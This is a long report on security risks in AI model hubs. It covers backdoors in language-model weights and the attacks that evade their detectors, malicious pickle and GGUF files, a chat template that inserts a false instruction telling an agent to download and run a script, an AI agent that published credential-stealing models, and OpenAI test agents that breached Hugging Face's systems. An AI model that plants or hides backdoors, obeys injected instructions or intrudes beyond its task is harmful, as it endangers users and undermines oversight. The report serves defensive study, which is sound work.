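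Khilar then tried to defeat the method with two attacks. The first left the layers that the method examines unchanged and disguised this with random noise. It reduced the method's success to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time. The second trained the model to keep the telltale score low, and had the same effect without reducing accuracy on ordinary or triggered prompts. Individual layers still contained traces of the trigger, but the method no longer detected them. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked in 97% of cases, so a user can't remove a backdoor by undoing the changes that revealed it.

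Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model to look for backdoors in other models. A program summarised the weight changes on one page, listing the words they affected most, and the language model compared this page with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoored models wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address after a trigger. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged only one of the 47 when the change of address was described as intended, which is useful because a customer may have asked for such a change.

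However, it flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which is a serious gap in the weights-only version because so many suppliers use LoRA. When the program instead ran the base and adapted models on six ordinary tasks and listed the differences in their output, the reviewer flagged 41 of the 48. The reviewer never found a backdoor that changed a single character of the address, and Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method. The main experiments used a model with 270 million weights. Khilar cites other work in which a weights-only detector for adapters separated clean and backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but had an AUC of 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) at 7 billion.

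All these comparisons need the correct base model. A user whose supplier has concealed the base, as Cursor initially did, can't make them.

### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that needs neither the weights nor a clean base model. The tester makes an ordinary request, such as for a joke or a coffee recipe, then feeds each answer back as the next input, up to ten times. The text drifts away from the original subject and may move towards the model's fine-tuning data.

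The test used 20 starting prompts on six backdoored models and on the clean versions of the same models. Each prompt started a chain in which the model's answers were fed back to it. Of the 120 chains on backdoored models, 23 exposed the backdoor, a recall of 19.2% per prompt. The method also raised two false alarms, giving a precision of 92.0% (23 of 25 alarms). Repeating the same prompt ten times without feeding back the answers exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

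A recall of 19.2% sounds poor, but a tester can use several prompts. If each had an independent 19.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

The real figure is probably lower, because the prompts all go to the same model and some models are much harder to expose than others. One of the six never revealed its backdoor in 20 attempts. If no prompt can expose that model, the average detection rate can't exceed five in six, or 83%, however many prompts are used. The other five models produced all 23 successes in 100 attempts, a rate of 23% per prompt. If prompts were independent within each of those models, ten prompts would expose about 93% of the five, or 77% of all six. Different prompts may also end up covering the same subjects, which would lower the figure further.

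The precision depends on the test having equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. Two false alarms in 120 chains is a rate of 1.7%. If only one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, the same rates would give a precision of about 10%. Shorter chains may help. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five models.

Their backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Eighty per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained malicious material, and the responses were explicit labels that a program could search for. This method would find much less if an attacker used 90 examples in a large dataset and the model answered with subtly faulty code. It is still an easy first check for someone who can only send text to a model.

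### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better scanners would not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any test that runs in a reasonable time, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their first result concerns users who can only query a model, and it relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can check the mark but nobody else can imitate it. The attacker builds a classifier that changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature, and can use the key to add one to almost any input with only a slight alteration. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which this classifier differs from the honestly trained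 version. The proof therefore holds if secure signatures exist.

A user with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The second result covers this case, but only for simple networks in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The attacker replaces those random numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden structure. Even someone with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the difference. The proof for one type of network assumes that no fast algorithm exists for a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The proof for the other type assumes the same about detecting a faint pattern in noisy data.

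People don't build commercial language models this way. Khilar cites later papers that extend the result to some pretrained image networks, including one that describes a type of deep network in which even unlimited computing power would not help the tester. All of these papers assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who has to work through poisoned training data may find it harder to hide a trigger. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if a network can learn a trigger from examples, a tester with the weights can also reconstruct it. If that is right, a malicious supplier of base models can hide a trigger better than someone who plants text on the web.

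### Defence without detection

A user who has found the trigger can defend against it. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) search for words that push a model's internal representation of a text far from its normal place, then block inputs containing those words and retrain the model to ignore them. They report finding at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 language models and nine tasks, and reducing the attacks' success to the level of clean models. But the search covers only words, so it can't find triggers based on a text's length or meaning.

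A user who finds no hidden behaviour in a model can still screen its inputs while it runs. Cui and colleagues tested a monitor that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught 99% of the inputs with P-Trojan's trigger but also stopped 10% of ordinary ones. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 ordinary requests a day would get about 100 false alarms.

Sometimes a user can remove the effect of a backdoor without ever knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed this for tasks in which the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the right answer *f*(*x*) is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number. Then for any *r*,

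*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

To get an answer for *x*, the user picks a large random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input looks random on its own, so any trigger in *x* almost certainly disappears. The user repeats this with different random numbers and takes a typical answer. This works even against an undetectable backdoor, as long as the model is right about most random inputs. But nobody knows a similar formula for reading X-rays or writing code.

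A user could also replace the model, but training a new one to copy its behaviour may not remove a backdoor. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, student models trained on a backdoored teacher's answers acquired part of its backdoor. Comparing the outputs of two models from unrelated suppliers is more promising, because an attacker would need a trigger that works on both to escape notice. They might manage this by planting text on the web, if both suppliers collected it.

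The most dependable safeguard for models that can take actions is to limit what they may do. The length-triggered model in the experiments by Wen and colleagues can leak a conversation by email only if the surrounding software lets it send email. If a person must approve each message, that person can stop the leak. These limits don't protect against a wrong diagnosis or a security hole in code, which do harm when somebody trusts the model's answer.

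## How can opening a model file compromise a computer?

Some model files can run an attacker's program on the user's computer, whereas a backdoor in the weights does its damage through the model's answers. In certain formats, the program runs as soon as the user's software opens the file. It can steal passwords or give a stranger control of the machine, and the file doesn't need to contain a working model. Files that carry such programs are rare on Hugging Face. Safe formats and settings stop the oldest methods of attack, but each protects only part of what a user downloads.

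### Pickle and the safer formats

While a program trains a model, it keeps the model in memory as objects, such as matrices, lists and settings. To save the model, it must convert these objects into a sequence of bytes. Pickle, a format built into the Python programming language, does this by recording instructions for rebuilding the objects. When a user loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions one at a time.

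In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the risky instructions into three groups. Import instructions fetch a function or another object from the software on the computer, invocation instructions run a function on inputs stored in the file, and alteration instructions change an existing object. Legitimate files need these instructions too. A legitimate file might fetch the function that builds a matrix and run it on the stored numbers, while a malicious one fetches the function that passes commands to the operating system and runs it on the attacker's command. These instructions run while the file loads, before the user gives the model any input. Pickle works this way by design, and Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources.

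Hugging Face's Safetensors format contains no instructions for a computer to run. The file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each matrix, and the rest is numbers. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loading software also rejects any file in which the listed matrices don't exactly fill the space after the header. GGUF also stores its weights as plain data, but programs that read it ignore anything after the last matrix, so an attacker can attach a whole program to the end of the file. The attached program does nothing until something extracts and runs it.

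Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Models Are Codes* that over 55% of the models on Hugging Face used pickle in July 2024. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The share has probably fallen, but it is unclear by how much because new and popular repositories differ too much from the platform as a whole. One of the pickle models, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

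### Safe weights in an unsafe package

Some repositories include their own Python code and a configuration file that points the loading software to it. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user switches on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Once the setting is on, the code can do harm whatever format the weights are in.

The setting protects users only if the software enforces it. In July 2026 the security company Zafran reported flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a repository run its own code without the user's consent. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces them to the same mistake of checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another. In one case, the loader looked for a Python file with a particular name even when the user had not asked for custom code,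 and the check overlooked that file. In another, an attacker could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the loading. Another variant worked when the user loaded a copy of the repository from their own disk.

An attacker could have exploited these flaws through a repository whose weights were all in safetensors, and a scan of the weights would have found nothing. Hugging Face had released a corrected version on 1 May, nearly three months before Zafran published its research, so by then only users with older versions were still exposed to these flaws. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models.

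Configuration files can be dangerous even without Python files beside them. The library Keras stores a description of a network's layers and looks up the matching components when it loads the model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw disclosed in early 2025 that let attackers use this look-up to run arbitrary code, even in the library's safe mode. Hugging Face added a detection rule from one security company, but other scanners on the platform still missed the attack weeks later.

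Chat templates normally run in a restricted environment, but they can do harm through the text they add to a conversation. Düzgün found three copies of a small model whose template checked the user's message for the words "What is". If the words were there, the template inserted a false system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it. The phrase acts like a backdoor trigger, but it is far easier to find than one in the weights because it is in a short program that anyone can read.

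The same investigation found two "uncensored" models with a Windows program attached to the end of the file. Their templates were clean until 26 November, when the publisher changed them so that the model would start every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into PowerShell, Windows' command-line program, would extract the hidden program and start it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

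Loading any of these five models did no harm by itself. The attacks needed either a user who would paste the command or an agent with permission to run it, and both are common.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

On 24 November, two days before the templates changed, an AI agent published a fake language model that combined several of these routes. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings of the security company JFrog. The model's configuration file pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to escape its restricted environment. The code collected passwords and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face.

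Fourteen seconds after publishing the model, the agent tested it on its own machine. The test posted the agent's keys and database password online, and the leaked data showed that the agent was an attack tool called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog doesn't know who was directing it. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that contained malicious code but no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent.

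The default settings of current software would have stopped parts of this attack. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, loads only objects on an approved list by default, which blocks the two pickle files. The transformers library runs templates in a restricted environment, which blocks the template. Neither default protects a user who has switched on `trust_remote_code`, and the second model relied only on that setting.

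### How common are malicious models?

Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. By mid-2024 it had found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Of the 91, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras. One group of ten models opened connections that would let an attacker control the user's computer. Others were demonstrations by security researchers and did no direct harm, so fewer than 91 were real attacks.

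On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found the five malicious models described above, or about one in 650,000. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day, though Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000.

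The rate in 2026 was about 84 times lower than in 2024, but this may not reflect an equal improvement in the platform's safety. Düzgün's scan concentrated on chat templates and GGUF files, while MalHug examined pickle and Keras files. A single-day scan also misses anything the platform has already removed, such as the repositories in JFrog's case.

The share of repositories is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk. In May 2026, a single repository impersonating an OpenAI release had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). Its malicious code was in a separate loading script.

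Removing a model from a platform doesn't delete existing copies either. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five models that Düzgün found. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one of the files still available on another platform, Ollama, with 173 downloads.

### A flag is not proof of malware

Because malicious models are so rare, even a very accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of clean repositories and catches every malicious one. On the whole of Hugging Face it would raise

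0.001 × 3,273,384 ≈ 3,270

false alarms to find five malicious models, so about one alarm in 650 would be real. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each, the five would cost about 550 hours of work.

Real scanners flag many more clean files than that. Hugging Face labels `getattr`, a common Python function, "unsafe" because an attacker could use it to reach dangerous functions. MalHug's first filter, which runs before its detailed analysis, found 3,775 pickle models that used `getattr`. Zhao and colleagues checked how the models used it and found no malicious case.

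Qin and colleagues collected 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories, of which Hugging Face had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They counted all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. A warning on a pickle file thus often means only that the file could do something dangerous. That is enough reason to look for a safetensors version, but not to accuse the supplier.

### Flagged models in public code

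Developers use flagged models despite warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%), which appeared 21,313 times in 5,040 repositories.

The most frequently mentioned model exists only for testing software. The second, which classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications on Hugging Face. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which used safetensors. Malicious instructions in the original model's pickle file don't normally pass into the fine-tuned model's file, because the fine-tuner's software writes new instructions when it saves the model, but they would already have run on the fine-tuner's computer.

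Nguyen and colleagues then analysed how 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, used the flagged models. Most passed the model's name straight to a loading function or stored it in a variable first. Some checked conditions before loading, but only to decide which model to load or whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the recurring patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its file matched a known hash. The method looked for common patterns, so an unusual project might still make these checks.

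The team also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could expose its particular weakness, and 553 lacked the relevant protection. For pickle-type weaknesses, 272 used loading functions with no built-in safeguard, and 261 left an available safeguard unset or switched it off. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code`.

Those figures probably overstate the danger for users with current software. The study counted PyTorch code as unprotected if it didn't mention the safeguard, but since version 2.6 the safeguard has been on unless the developer switches it off. The same line of code can therefore be dangerous or fairly safe, depending on which version is installed. A name in the code also doesn't prove that anyone ran that code, and the study didn't look for actual attacks.

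### How scanners work and why they miss things

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it. They identify the functions the file would fetch and check them against a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Hugging Face uses several such tools alongside ordinary antivirus software. Qin and colleagues compared three well-known scanners, mainly on benign files but also on some attacks designed to evade detection.

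| Scanner | What it compares functions with | Share of test files it could scan | Share of scanned benign files it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Dangerous functions | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Dangerous and safe functions | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Safe functions | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The benign files were the 21 marked "unsafe" and 685 for which Hugging Face had no result, so the rates may differ for a typical download. Still, Fickling flagged nearly all of them, which would make it useless to most people. ModelScan avoided many false alarms but failed to read almost a third of the files.

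Attackers can exploit differences between a scanner and the software that later loads the model. A pickle file often sits inside an archive, and if the two programs search the archive differently, the scanner may miss the part that the loader runs. A file can also refer to a function indirectly, so that the name the scanner looks for doesn't appear. ModelScan missed every test file that used one such method, Fickling couldn't scan them, and PickleScan flagged them all.

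People sometimes download a malicious model file before the hosting platform's scanners detect it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a tiny pickle file that gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded it. After three days and 108 downloads, every scanner on the platform had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, imitates Python's pickle interpreter step by step without carrying out the dangerous operations. It records what the file would do with each function, and an automated analyser checks whether this looks like ordinary rebuilding of a model. On 959 benign and 92 malicious files, it missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the benign files, about seven. At that rate, the 9,544 pickle files the team found in popular repositories would produce about 67 false alarms, which a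 small team could check. However, the 92 malicious files mostly represent known kinds of attack, so DITTO may not detect new kinds as reliably.

### Watching the model run

Digregorio and colleagues' tool, RE-MOAT, runs a model and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, contacting another computer or starting a program. A harmless model needs only a few kinds of access while it loads, answers or trains, and these are much the same for every model that uses a given library, so RE-MOAT flags any request outside the expected set. The method doesn't depend on the file format, and it can detect an attack that begins only when the model answers a question.

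The team observed no false alarms and no missed attacks in tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from earlier research. If the Hugging Face models are typical, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.004%. That would still allow up to about 126 false alarms across 3.27 million repositories, far fewer than 3,270.

Running a model takes longer than reading its file, and the tester has to run it on an isolated machine. Malware may also hide its harmful behavior during a test. The Windows program in the GGUF files, for example, checked whether it was running in a test environment. RE-MOAT would also be unlikely to flag those files, because loading them does nothing unusual and the model only prints text.

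### Safe defaults and isolation

A restricted loader allows only approved functions, so it can block an attack that no scanner has encountered before, but it also blocks some benign models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool that works out which functions each library needs, failed to load 51 of 252 benign models. The 252 included 51 models from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and PickleBall failed to load 36 of those. A developer whose model won't load can often turn off the restriction with one setting, and Nguyen and colleagues give an example of code that does this for a flagged model.

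Isolation helps when someone has to open a risky file. A hospital could open a pickle file on a separate machine that has no patient records, passwords or internet connection, and save the weights there as safetensors. Malicious code might still run, but there would be little for it to steal and no way to send it out. If the machine has to download models, its administrator can allow downloads from Hugging Face and block uploads. In JFrog's case, a firewall that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the stolen keys through.

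Users can also pin a repository to the exact version they inspected, so that later changes to its template or code don't reach them automatically. For GGUF files, they can supply a template they have read instead of the one in the file. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for suspicious templates and hidden data, and writes a clean copy with the same weights. A clean copy or a conversion to safetensors removes a program hidden in the file but preserves any backdoor in the weights.

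## How far can the hosting platform be trusted?

A model file can pass every scanner and still come from an impostor. People who download a model rely on the host, usually Hugging Face, to identify its publisher, deliver the file the publisher uploaded, and keep the name pointing to that model. They also assume that nobody has broken into the platform and that it applies its rules evenly.

An account name on Hugging Face doesn't prove who runs the account, and a stranger may be able to take over the name after its owner leaves. Users can protect themselves against much of this risk by recording exactly which version of a model they tested, but that doesn't help if the publisher was dishonest from the start.

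### Who published the model?

In May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter impersonated Privacy Filter, a real model that OpenAI had released under its own account, openai. The fake repository copied the real model's card almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer, the security company that reported it. The page included instructions to run a script, which installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers.

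The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* attributes most of the likes to automated accounts and adds that the repository reached first place on the platform's trending list.

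That many downloads in 18 hours is nearly four a second. A program can easily request the same file repeatedly, so the count doesn't show how many people ran the script. Even when nobody inflates the count, it has the same problem to a lesser extent, because a company's servers may download a model again each time they start. An attacker who inflates the count exploits users who judge a model by its popularity, as most of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed do.

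The copied card shows that good documentation is also weak evidence of a supplier's identity. Following a link to the hub from the supplier's own website is safer. This works for OpenAI, but not for a hobbyist without a website.

Lookalike names are fairly common. In 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones. They found 1,574 possible lookalikes, about one model in 650, and saw suspicious or harmful features in 10.4% of them (about 164). They also found 302 accounts with lookalike names among 127,011 organisation accounts, and judged 4.8% of those 302 clearly malicious.

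Many of the other lookalikes are probably legitimate, since people who publish a smaller version of a popular model naturally give it a similar name. But the search covered only imitations of the 100 most popular models. A search for small misspellings could also miss a case like Privacy Filter, where the fake had the same model name as the original and an account name that differed by more than a typo.

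### Names that pass to a stranger

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and software often requests a model by this name alone. This is risky because when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the old name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed this in *Model Namespace Reuse*, written for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

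Their example is an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry get an error, so somebody may notice before a stranger claims the name. A takeover is harder to spot if another company has bought DentalAI and moved the model to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. If the buyer later deletes the DentalAI account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the programs receive the stranger's model, without anyone seeing an error at any point.

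Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. In each service's catalogue, they found models whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. For each test, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them access to the machine running it. The code worked on both services. On Google's, it reached only an isolated environment with limited permissions, but on Microsoft's it gave them the permissions of the customer's deployment, which an attacker could use as a foothold in that customer's cloud account. They removed the code after each demonstration.

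They also found thousands of open-source projects, some well known, that request models by names anyone could claim. Kaggle, a Google platform for data science, also offered several models with such names.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose accounts have disappeared, marks these models "verification unsuccessful" and stops customers from deploying them. The scan could still miss an account name that someone re-registers within hours of its deletion. Google's scan is the only fix that Saraf and Balassiano describe, and they wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

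*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026; not the Gu who led *BadNets*) also reports that Hugging Face lets people reuse the names of deleted accounts. It recommends following the code-sharing platform GitHub, which restricts the reuse of its most important names.

Gu and colleagues found a related problem with web addresses. Hugging Face hosts applications as well as models, and it forms an application's address by joining the account name and the application name with a hyphen. An application called "space-name" from the account "user" therefore gets the same address as one called "name" from the account "user-space". If the original application is removed, a stranger can claim its address by creating the other one, and any outside website that displayed the original will then display the stranger's application. Gu and colleagues found 152 websites that displayed applications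 from Hugging Face, nine of which were open to this kind of takeover.

### Pinning a download to one version

Hugging Face stores each model in Git, a system that keeps every saved version of a set of files. Git gives each version, or revision, an identifier computed from its contents and history, so changing any file produces a different identifier. Loading software normally takes the latest version under a given name. A developer can pin the download to one particular version instead:

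`from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry", revision="abcdef1234567890")`

(The identifier here is made up, and real ones are longer.) Pinning keeps out the publisher's later changes and also protects against a change of owner. If a stranger takes over the name, the new repository won't contain the pinned version, so the download should fail instead of delivering the stranger's model. The developer has to give the identifier itself, because the publisher can move a label such as "main" to a newer version.

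Pinning a model does not remove a backdoor from the version the developer chose, and it keeps out corrections until someone changes the identifier. If the publisher deletes the model, the download stops working, so Saraf and Balassiano advise organisations with sensitive systems to scan the model and keep their own copy. They also recommend searching a project's code for model names in unexpected places, such as default settings and comments.

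Pinning still relies on Hugging Face to return the right files for the identifier. To avoid this, a developer can compute a hash of each file during testing and compare it with the hashes of later downloads. This takes minutes, though the mismatched hash that *BadNets* reported in 2017 suggests that people rarely do it. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed, and the supplier would need to sign the file to show who made it.

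### The July 2026 breach

On 16 July 2026 the platform announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. The intruder later turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents reached several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let them in, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It brought in outside specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

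Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to review recent activity on their accounts. It was still working out whether the agents had accessed customer or partner data, and promised to contact anyone affected. That question was still open a few days later, according to the Axios article *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

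The company's most important statement for people who had downloaded models was that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are the applications it hosts). It was more definite about its own software packages, which it said it had "verified clean". That wording implies that it checked the packages themselves, whereas finding no evidence of tampering may mean only that investigators saw no sign of it in the records they examined.

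Those records included a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face analysed with its own AI agents. The company said the intruder took tens of thousands of actions. Any gap between the two figures could be because one event covers several actions or because the log is incomplete. To verify the models directly, investigators would have had to compare about three million repositories with copies or hashes stored where the intruder couldn't reach them. The disclosure doesn't mention such a comparison.

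The statement also covers only tampering with public material. It doesn't cover whether anyone copied a private model, which a company that kept one on the platform would want to know.

Tampering with a popular model still seems unlikely, because thousands of users have earlier copies and a changed file would have a different hash. Users who recorded their model's hash before July can check whether it was changed by downloading the model again and comparing hashes. Anyone who first downloaded a little-known model that month has nothing to compare it with, unless the publisher or another user kept an earlier copy.

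It wasn't the platform's first breach. Gu and colleagues cite an incident in 2024 in which unauthorised access exposed secrets belonging to several users.

### Applications hosted on model hubs

A Space lets visitors try a model, or sometimes fine-tune one, in their browser without downloading anything, but they send their data to a program that a stranger may have written. Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face and two other platforms, Replicate and ModelScope, between September 2024 and December 2025. They searched them automatically for security problems and checked random samples of the results by hand.

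| Problem | Cases flagged | Confirmed in the sample | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor's input could run commands on the server | 1,442 | 83 of 300 | About 400 |
| The application writes secrets, such as access keys, to its log | 936 | 94 of 500 | About 175 |

Most of the flagged cases were therefore false alarms. The search also missed at least five real problems, which the researchers found by examining 100 high-risk applications it hadn't flagged.

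The logs are a danger to visitors as well as developers. Hugging Face showed the log button only to an application's developer, but any user could get a public application's log another way. Replicate's logs were open only to someone who knew a long random identifier. The researchers found 9,372 applications that log what visitors type. Judging by the labels on the input fields, 62 of them log medical information such as patients' histories or medication. A doctor who tests a model by pasting in a patient's history could expose that history to strangers. Visitors' requests may also share one running copy of the application, and the platforms leave it to developers to delete temporary files between visits.

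Twenty-seven applications contained software backdoors, hidden code that can, for example, let an outsider run commands on the server. Some had been online for more than a year, and another account had duplicated at least one of them. One malicious application belonged to an account named facebook-llama, which a visitor could easily mistake for Meta's. By the time the researchers wrote their paper, the platforms had removed eight of the 27.

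Fine-tuning through an application can also spread code. When a customer does this on Replicate, the platform creates a new application in the customer's account and copies the original developer's code into it, without explicitly telling the customer. The researchers counted 1,327 applications created this way. A customer who checks only the new weights would miss any malicious code in the application.

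Hugging Face fixed several of the problems and paid the researchers $2,369 in rewards. But when the researchers contacted individual developers, they didn't mention platform-wide flaws such as the readable logs, because the platforms had not yet fixed them.

### Do other catalogues check publishers more carefully?

A company can't assume that a cloud provider's catalogue is more selective than an open hub. Google's catalogue puts a green tick beside certain models from Hugging Face to show that Google has verified that they can run on Vertex AI. The tick doesn't verify the publisher's identity, and Saraf and Balassiano found it beside models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. Google's daily scan now also checks that the account still exists. A customer has better evidence of a model's origin if the catalogue's operator got the files directly from the supplier, so customers have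 reason to ask whether it did.

ModelScope, a Chinese hub that is open to outside developers, has stricter rules for applications than Hugging Face. Developers must build them on one of the platform's official base images, which are ready-made software environments, and only an application's administrators can read its log. Hugging Face accepts any base image. Gu and colleagues studied ten kinds of attack and list Hugging Face as exposed to all ten, Replicate to seven and ModelScope to four. This may be partly because Hugging Face has more features for an attacker to use. ModelScope's restrictions make applications safer, but they don't establish who published a model.

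### Models stripped of safeguards

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is much less clear how the policy applies to the many models that users have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. One common method, abliteration, removes a small part of a model's internal machinery that determines whether it refuses. In July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2% of its models, not counting altered models that uploaders didn't tag.

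In early October the platform removed a model whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. It was an altered version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model. In November, Stokel-Walker found other models still online with similar advertising, and some less explicitly labelled ones from the same account. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only the GLM-5.3 version.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the platform is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but models with the safeguards already removed save them the work. The risk is real, since Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 exploited known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, replies that the process merely makes a model answer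 questions and doesn't imply that anyone will misuse it.

Hugging Face's own experience partly supports Weidmann's side. When the company tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the request because the log was full of attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release, not a stripped version, but the episode shows that defenders also need models that will handle dangerous material.

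A rule about what a model was designed for is hard to apply evenly, because the clearest evidence of its purpose is often the uploader's description. If the platform removes only models with incriminating titles, an uploader can publish the same weights under a neutral title. The policy therefore gives users little assurance about any particular model. A company that chooses a fine-tuned model because the base model did well in safety tests should repeat those tests on the version it downloads.

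The platform sometimes acts faster against ordinary malware, as in JFrog's case, where it responded the same day. But most of the backdoored applications were still online when Gu and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Concentration and Nvidia's purchase

According to The AI Wire's figures, roughly 48,000 models make up nearly all downloads from Hugging Face. Many accounts have several of these popular models, so the number of publishers must be well below 48,000. A platform could realistically verify the identities of that many publishers, but it would still have to display their verified status clearly enough for visitors to notice when an impostor lacks it.

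Nvidia is a major publisher on Hugging Face and its prospective owner. Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls the company the platform's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

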